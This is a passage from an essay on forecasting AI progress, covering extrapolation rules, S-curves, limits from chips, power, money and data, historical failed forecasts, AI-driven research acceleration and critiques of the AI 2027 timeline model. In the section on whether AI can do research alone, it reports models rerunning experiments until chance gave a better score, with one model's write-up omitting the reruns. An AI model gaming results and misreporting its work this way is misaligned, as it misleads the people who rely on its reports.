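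The assumption that people write about AI at a random moment in the trend's life is just as doubtful. If twice as many people ask about a trend when it is twice as old, most of the people who ask will do so late in its life, and the chance of it ending within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. If interest is greatest at the start and falls steadily to zero by the end, the chance is (2/9)², or 5%. Without evidence about when people ask, the rule can't give a figure as precise as 22%.

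The rule works even less well for levels than for dates. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an S-curve is near the bottom or the top most of the time, so at a random moment the time horizon is unlikely to be about half its ceiling. A logistic curve is between 25% and 75% of its ceiling for only 24% of the time it takes to rise from 1% to 99%.

Even so, the rule is useful against confident claims in either direction. Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI progress to level off soon should either model what drives it or explain why they reject the default. This is reasonable, but it applies to optimists too. If a forecast needs the trend to continue for ten more years, the rule puts the chance of that at 7/17, or 41%.

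### One S-curve after another

Sceptics can answer that AI progress may be a series of S-curves rather than a single mysterious trend, with a new method taking over as the last one levels off. The essay's own example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, each improving until it reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

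Ge and colleagues make this argument about AI. In their view, extending METR's line amounts to predicting that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving. Such breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee of more. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each new breakthrough has an 80% chance of arriving before growth from the previous one runs out. The chance that the next three all arrive in time is then about 51%.

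This is a good objection to treating the exponential as a law of nature, but it's less useful for predicting a date. Someone could have said the same before reasoning models arrived, and would have been wrong. The 80% also needs a justification. A past run of breakthroughs is weak evidence about the next if they depend mostly on luck, but if they follow from spending more on research, they may continue as long as the funding does.

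Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as its components level off, and finally flattens. If four equal components levelled off one by one, a doubling time that began at six months would lengthen to about 8, 12 and then 24 months. METR's doubling times became shorter instead. A series of S-curves can produce shorter doubling times only if new components arrive later or have larger effects than the old ones, as reasoning does in the model the researchers fitted to the data.

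*METR Time Horizons* offers a more specific version of the sceptics' case. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. Raising that share from tiny to large can speed up progress for a while, but the share can't exceed 100%. This is a better forecast than a fitted sigmoid because it gives a cause as well as a date. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year.

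AI's contribution to research may already be a new component. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research, and observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. A sceptic can reasonably call this one more S-curve with its own ceiling. But AI that contributes to research could also help find the next breakthrough, in which case the handovers would no longer be independent and the 51% would be too low.

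### How soon a slowdown would show

Even if growth in AI did slow down, forecasters might not be able to tell for some time. Take the invented measure that doubles every year, with shocks of 0.3 and six years of data. Suppose its growth rate permanently halves. After t years, the logarithm of the measure will be 0.35t below the old trend. For this to fall outside the 95% range from the random walk, it must satisfy

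0.35t > 1.96 × √(0.09 × (t + t²/6))

which takes about five and a half years. By then the old trend would be nearly seven times too high. If the forecaster somehow knew the old growth rate exactly, the t²/6 would disappear and the wait would shrink to just under three years.

Even without any slowdown in the underlying trend, the same measure would grow at less than half its usual rate in about one year out of eight. A forecaster who reacted sooner, by announcing a plateau after every such year, would raise many false alarms.

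## Looking for the limit in the inputs

The causes of growth can sometimes show where it will stop when the growth curve can't. In Astral Codex Ten's airspeed example, a good engineer could have calculated the last engine's top speed, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor.

To use this method, a forecaster splits the trend into inputs that multiply together. The computing power of a data centre, for example, is the money spent on its hardware multiplied by the computing power that each dollar buys. Each input has a current level L, a yearly growth factor g and a limit M, which it reaches after

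ln(M/L) / ln(g)

years. The trend has to change by the earliest of these dates unless something can replace the exhausted input. If nothing can, the inputs that are still growing give the new, slower trend.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025, performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 2.52 a year, with higher spending contributing a factor of 2 and better hardware only 1.26. If spending stopped growing, performance would double only every three years.

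### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. The fastest desktop chips went from about 33 million steps a second (33 megahertz) in 1990 to 3 billion (3 gigahertz) in 2002, doubling about every 22 months. In 2001 the chip industry's shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, projected about 6.7 gigahertz for 2007 and nearly 29 for 2016. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, just after cancelling a 4-gigahertz version. In 2016 desktop chips still ran at about 4 gigahertz, so the roadmap's projection was about seven times the actual speed.

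Clock speeds had risen so easily because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor's switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k, C falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k². They can then raise f by a factor of k, and the transistor still uses only 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

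But the voltage couldn't keep falling, because transistors that switch at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off, roughly ten times as much for every tenth of a volt that the switching voltage drops. With V fixed, the lower capacitance and the higher clock speed cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Heat per unit of area then rises by k², so it doubles each generation if k is 1.4. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by 40%.

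Voltage was therefore the input to watch. It had fallen from 5 volts to about 1.4 by the early 2000s, and two more generations of shrinking, or about four years, would have brought it to 0.7. The roadmap warned of trouble by marking many of its targets as having no known manufacturing solution. It included those targets anyway, perhaps because engineers had always found a solution before.

Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, so more fit on each chip, and manufacturers used them to build several processors per chip. Programs that could divide up their work, including those that train AI, continued to speed up. A forecaster who correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising would have been wrong to conclude that computing power would level off.

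### Aircraft speed

The official airspeed record rose from 755 kilometres an hour in 1939, set by a propeller plane, to 3,332 in 1965, set by a plane with jet engines that worked partly as ramjets (engines that use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air). That is a doubling every 12 years. At the same rate, the record would now be about 110,000 kilometres an hour, nearly three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Instead, it is 3,530, set by an American SR-71 spy plane in July 1976.

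In the late 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration forecast that airlines would have about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American model in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

Physics allowed much higher speeds. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 kilometres an hour in 1967. But each doubling of speed saves passengers half as much time as the previous one. If an ordinary jet takes seven hours to cross the Atlantic, doubling its speed saves 3.5 hours, and doubling it again saves another 1.75. Fuel use, heat and noise also increase with speed. The limiting input was what customers and governments would pay, and a forecaster looking only at engines would have missed it.

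### The population that was due to become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants. Under ordinary exponential growth the exponent would be 1. The three researchers suggested that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population should grow by a higher percentage. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and obtained

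N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Each doubling takes about half the time left until 2026.87, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster didn't literally expect this and was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. But the equation worked for decades. The table compares it with United Nations estimates.

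| Mid-year | Equation, billions | Estimated population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| *13 November 2026* | *Infinite* | *8.3* |

In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

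The growth rate was a much earlier warning sign. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the equation predicted that it would keep rising. By 1987 the equation predicted growth of about 2.5%, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. The population was still ahead of the equation's schedule only because of its earlier lead.

*End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000 and faults the equation for leaving out finite resources. That criticism of the mathematics is fair, but it doesn't explain the departure, because the world didn't run out of food. Births fell from about five per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today, as incomes rose and education and contraception spread. A forecaster who looked for the limit in farmland would have missed this decline.

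A forecaster could at least have shown that the equation had to fail. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population couldn't grow by more than about 25% a year. The equation required faster growth than that from late 2022 onward. Such a calculation gives the latest possible date for the end of a trend, but the trend may end decades earlier, as this one did.

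### Chips and electricity

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in 2023 was exceptional because companies were rushing to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, so the slowdown may not be the start of a plateau. The current rate is the same as the one Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

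According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, limited chip production in 2025, not the supply of processors themselves. Manufacturers can relieve this kind of shortage by building more factories, so it is more likely to delay growth than to end it. Newer chips also do more useful work than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

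The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Our World in Data estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, although about half of the models, including many of the newest, have no figure. If training runs grow 4.3-fold a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, a run's share of that capacity rises by 65% a year. A developer that starts with 5% of the world's capacity would need all of it in six years. Developers can reduce the share they need by training for longer, but they also need chips to serve customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

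Electricity has a more obvious limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide power consumption of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state. The world now generates about 3,600 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI computing now uses 30 gigawatts and that doubles every year, it will reach a tenth of current world generation in 3.6 years.

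Some countries would run short of electricity sooner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. At that share, AI would use a fifth of current American electricity generation in a little over two years. Companies could build their own power plants or move data centres abroad, so growth at that point would be difficult but not impossible.

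### Money

Companies also can't keep increasing their spending at the current rate for long. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. At that growth rate, the companies' spending would reach 5% of current world output in about three and a half years.

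The companies could run short of cash before that. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They could then borrow or sell shares, but only while lenders and investors expect a return. A panic among investors could slow AI even if nothing were wrong with the technology, as the collapse in funding slowed animal organ transplants.

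Revenue from AI is the obvious replacement. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises. This can make total revenue look superexponential until Anthropic makes up nearly all of it.

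Anthropic's spending on computing was close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $640 billion a year after two more years, nearly as much as the four technology companies plan to spend this year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow almost as fast to pay for this.

### Data

AI developers have also been using more text. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the datasets for large language models were doubling every eight months. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens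 in 2025. If datasets kept doubling every eight months from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the spring of 2027.

Training text may be the input with the best substitutes. Developers can reuse text, have models write more of it, or train models on their own successful attempts at tasks. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers keep finding ways past "data walls", but doubts that anyone knows how long they can continue. Training on successful attempts is harder where success is poorly defined, so a shortage of text might slow progress in law or history more than in mathematics.

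| Input | Recent growth | What limits it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.5-fold a year | Memory and packaging factories | More efficient chips and software |
| Electricity | Doubling every year | Power plants and grid connections | On-site power, other countries |
| Capital spending | Up to 80% in 2026 | Cash, then investors' patience | Revenue from AI |
| Text | Doubling every eight months | What people have written | Generated text, practice on tasks |

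None of these limits gives a ceiling for AI's capability. The limit on money is the closest we have to a date, because chips and electricity both depend on it. At present growth rates, money becomes a serious constraint around 2030.

### AI as a research input

Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, and finding them takes researchers and experiments. AI can now do part of this work, so this input could grow faster just as the others slow down. The evidence that it is already growing faster comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which applies to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that figure. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed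 about fifteen employees and examined internal data. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which would tend to hide an acceleration.

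METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify that guess, but they can judge whether it is plausible by estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for it to be true.

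Cotra tries to answer this. Let c be the growth that comes from training compute and s the growth that comes from better algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must supply

2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

which is 2 + c/s times what they supplied before. If the two sources used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must have tripled. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their own work, the work must speed up by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about 10, with great uncertainty.

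Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra's estimate, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data. The trial has become harder to run, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

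Kwa (2026) starts instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

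Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, and some of the extra progress comes from those purchases. Tadepalli uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

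If labour and computing power for experiments both grow tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold, but a tenfold increase in labour alone would speed it up only 3.5-fold. AI's help with research therefore depends partly on the supply of chips. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use separate computing power.

Some research inputs are growing too fast to last. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, a researcher who uses $1,000 worth a month now would use about $4 million worth a month after a year.

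### Can AI do the research alone?

METR's estimate is for AI working with human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do a whole project by themselves. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to improve a trained model, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

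Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After adjusting for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short of the original result.

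The test covers only one technique, and matching a published technique is a hard standard because most ideas that human researchers try don't work either. Still, the models struggled even when they seemed to have the answer, so a lack of good ideas isn't the only obstacle.

The result is compatible with METR's, which also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But the result is harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up of researchers' work. At that speed, everything that AI doesn't speed up, including choosing ideas and checking results, can take at most a tenth of the old working time. Owen and Bye found that people had to check every result. Anthropic's internal models may need less checking, but that is hard to judge from outside the company.

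### Weighing the two forces

A rough calculation shows how far AI's help with research could offset a shortage of money. Suppose training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and better algorithms are worth another threefold, for combined growth of about 13-fold. Suppose also that the time horizon then doubles every four months, and that the rate of doubling is proportional to the logarithm of combined growth. If spending stops growing, training compute grows only 1.26-fold a year, from better hardware.

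| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Combined | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4.3-fold | 3-fold | 13-fold | 4.0 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.26-fold | 3-fold | 3.8-fold | 7.7 months |
| Spending stops growing, AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress | 1.26-fold | 9-fold | 11-fold | 4.2 months |
| Spending continues, AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress | 4.3-fold | 9-fold | 39-fold | 2.8 months |

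In the third case, AI's help almost exactly offsets the end of growth in spending. A forecaster watching only the time horizon would see hardly any change, although the trend would now depend on a different input.

That trend would also be more fragile. When spending stops growing, the computing power for experiments nearly stops growing too. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress without extra computing power takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. The labour required keeps rising as ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to keep getting better at research just to hold the rate steady.

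## Going from a trend to a forecast of general AI

Even if a growth rate holds, it gives a date only for the quantity it describes. To turn "this measure doubles every T months" into "general AI by year Y", a forecaster must also choose the level at which the measure would amount to general AI. If the measure is now at L and that level is M, general AI is

T × log₂(M/L)

months away. If M is wrong by a factor of F, the date moves by T × log₂ F months. With a doubling time of seven months, a level ten times too low makes the forecast almost two years too early.

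The formula also assumes that T stays constant and that gains on the measured tasks carry over to other work. A forecast about jobs or the economy must also assume that people will use AI for the work it can do. Forecasters have argued this way since the 1980s, when they extrapolated computing power to the level of the human brain.

### Computing power and the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ calculations a second. He expected a machine that fast to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and humanlike intelligence to come with it. The hardware arrived early, in 2003, when Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million. But neither this machine nor the much faster ones of 2010 showed humanlike intelligence.

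Ten years after the book, Moravec raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ calculations a second, because robot vision programs needed about a billion a second to match the retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large. Moravec now expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, which was about right. A graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $2,000 does roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2019, and computers to pass for people in conversation by 2029. The hardware forecast was too optimistic. At the 2025 card's price, $1,000 buys about 1/400 of that computing power, or about 1/25 at the lowest precision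 that AI programs can use.

Yet in late 2026, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much better than Moravec's of 2010, even though Moravec was better at predicting hardware. AI improved largely because companies trained it in data centres that cost billions, and their spending grew far faster than the price of computing fell, so the price of a home computer was the wrong measure. The computing power needed was also uncertain. Moravec's first estimate and Kurzweil's differ by a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that difference shifts the forecast by 16 years, even if both forecasters agree on the trend.

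Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has credited Kurzweil's book with shaping his early belief that human-level AI would arrive around 2028. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. His forecast has hardly changed since. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in September Legg still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. He also rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already general AI.

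According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Legg put the chance at over 50% on 25 November, with 65% as a provisional figure. If "by 2028" in his earlier forecast included 2028 itself, the deadline is now a year earlier, so the change is larger than 15 points. Legg's forecast has held up very well, but it is a single forecast, and people remember it partly because it held up.

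Kurzweil plotted milestones in the history of life and technology, which come closer together towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, objected that the same kind of data fit an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected 13 sets of such milestones and fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. He preferred the logistic curve, partly on common-sense grounds, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would now fall.

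Modis's logistic curve peaked around 2000, near the end of his data, which is where logistic curves fitted to incomplete data tend to bend. Computing power and AI have continued to grow exponentially since. Modis was right that the milestones couldn't establish endless acceleration, but neither could they establish a peak around 2000. Both the exponential and logistic curves also depend on who chose the milestones, because people tend to list more events from the recent past.

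### A range of thresholds

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced the single brain-based estimate with a probability distribution. Cotra's biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its starting points, or anchors, ranged from the computation a brain does while growing to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, to that done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. Other anchors were based on artificial neural networks roughly comparable to the brain.

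Cotra gave each anchor a weight (5% for a human lifetime, 10% for evolution) and projected how much computation developers could afford each year as prices fell, algorithms improved and spending rose. She then estimated the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the share of the distribution of computing requirements that developers could afford by then.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, gives the median forecast in Cotra's report as around 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years after the report, and the review cites recalculations with newer data that give about 2030. Most of that shift came from faster growth in computing and algorithms, not from new knowledge about brains.

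Faster growth also makes the choice of threshold less important. If computing power doubles every two years, a threshold that is 1,000 times too low makes the forecast 20 years too early. If training compute and better algorithms together grow 13-fold a year, the same mistake makes it 2.7 years too early. If spending stops growing and the combined rate falls to 3.8-fold a year, the error is 5.2 years. Even at the fastest of these rates, the smallest and largest anchors give dates 15 years apart.

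Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the method a trick that never works. He argued that the computation needed depends on which algorithms people have discovered, and that we can't learn this from the brain or from evolutionary history. This is a good objection to any single anchor. For example, Google's PaLM language model passed the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ in 2022 without becoming transformative. The distribution across anchors is harder to dismiss, because a forecaster who rejects every anchor still needs some idea of how much computation might be enough.

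### How AI 2027 got its date

The best-known forecast based on time horizons is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on sigmoids, helped write AI 2027.

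In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, the forecasters later complained that newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The most likely year is usually earlier than the median in such forecasts because they include a small chance of very late dates.

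In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a detailed criticism of the timeline model behind the scenario. The model predicts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In its simpler version, AI starts in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each put about 40% probability on exponential growth in the time horizon and about 40% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

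The model runs until the time horizon reaches the level the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years. The model then adds some months for the AI to become cheap enough and shortens the whole period to allow for AI's help with research.

Under the superexponential assumption, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

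The result stays below 45 months however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how the date depends on the threshold and the growth assumption. The dates are calculated from April 2025, with 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. They leave out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Growth in the time horizon | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years | Difference |
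|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | February 2031 | October 2034 | 44 months |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | January 2029 | May 2031 | 28 months |
| Starts at 4.5 months, each doubling 5% shorter | April 2028 | July 2029 | 15 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | September 2027 | May 2028 | 8 months |
| Each doubling 20% shorter | December 2026 | February 2027 | 2 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80. With a constant seven-month doubling time, this puts their forecast dates almost four years apart, but with the 10% assumption the dates are only eight months apart. The superexponential curve therefore brings the date forward and also makes it look much more certain than it is, because the forecasts are close together despite the disagreement about what a superhuman coder would need.

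### The dispute over the superexponential

As titotal pointed out, the superexponential curve barely depends on AI's current time horizon. If the horizon had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the 10% curve would have reached 1.5 months by January 2029, only 15 months later. The original model also fixed the 10%, although it gave the starting doubling time a wide range.

The forecasters gave several reasons for the assumption. One is that going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long tasks. They estimated that it would be about half as difficult, which is what you get if each of six doublings is 10% easier than the last (0.9⁶ = 0.53). titotal doubted this because a year-long project takes experience, whereas an amateur with good tutorials can often manage a week-long one, and because AI has far fewer examples of long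 projects to learn from. Another reason was that general AI should eventually have an unlimited time horizon, but the forecasters were unsure whether the horizon METR measures would ever become unlimited.

The remaining reason was that growth had recently sped up, but many curves can fit a recent speed-up. titotal fitted the superexponential curve and another upward-bending curve to METR's data. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

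Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, agreed to correct several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty, but said the critique did not overturn their main conclusion. They preferred a more complicated version of the model, which uses the time horizon for only part of the forecast and then adds estimates for the remaining obstacles. titotal thought that version was worse, because it appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's median date was four years later when the model left out AI's help with research.

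Other readers disagreed about how useful a flawed model is. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes expected the model to match past data too closely. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's critique, and its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code.

titotal was right that the evidence didn't justify this particular curve. But removing it doesn't make the forecast comfortable. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months still gives January 2029 for the lower threshold. The curve has also not done badly so far. From April 2025 to November 2026 it implies an average doubling time of about 3.6 months, which happens to match METR's latest figure of roughly 110 days. That figure is for a 50% success rate, though, and a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would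 match it just as well. The two differ in what comes next, because the superexponential curve would now have the time horizon doubling every 2.6 months.

### Three revisions in 2026

The forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. In a new model published at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April the median had moved to mid-2028. Part of the change came from cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and part from cutting the required time horizon from three years to one.

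On a plain exponential, lowering the threshold by a factor of three brings the forecast forward by 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months. So a third to a half of the whole revision came from a new judgement about what an automated coder needs rather than from faster growth.

In August the AI Futures Project went further, conceding that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. It added two measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In a simplified version of the forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI doubled engineers' speed, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19,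 which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

The threshold is easier to defend than a time horizon, but the starting point is now in doubt. A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thought this was biased downwards, while a survey of Anthropic's staff found an average of 4. The table, which counts from August 2026, shows how much the starting point matters.

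| Uplift today | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had set the inputs.

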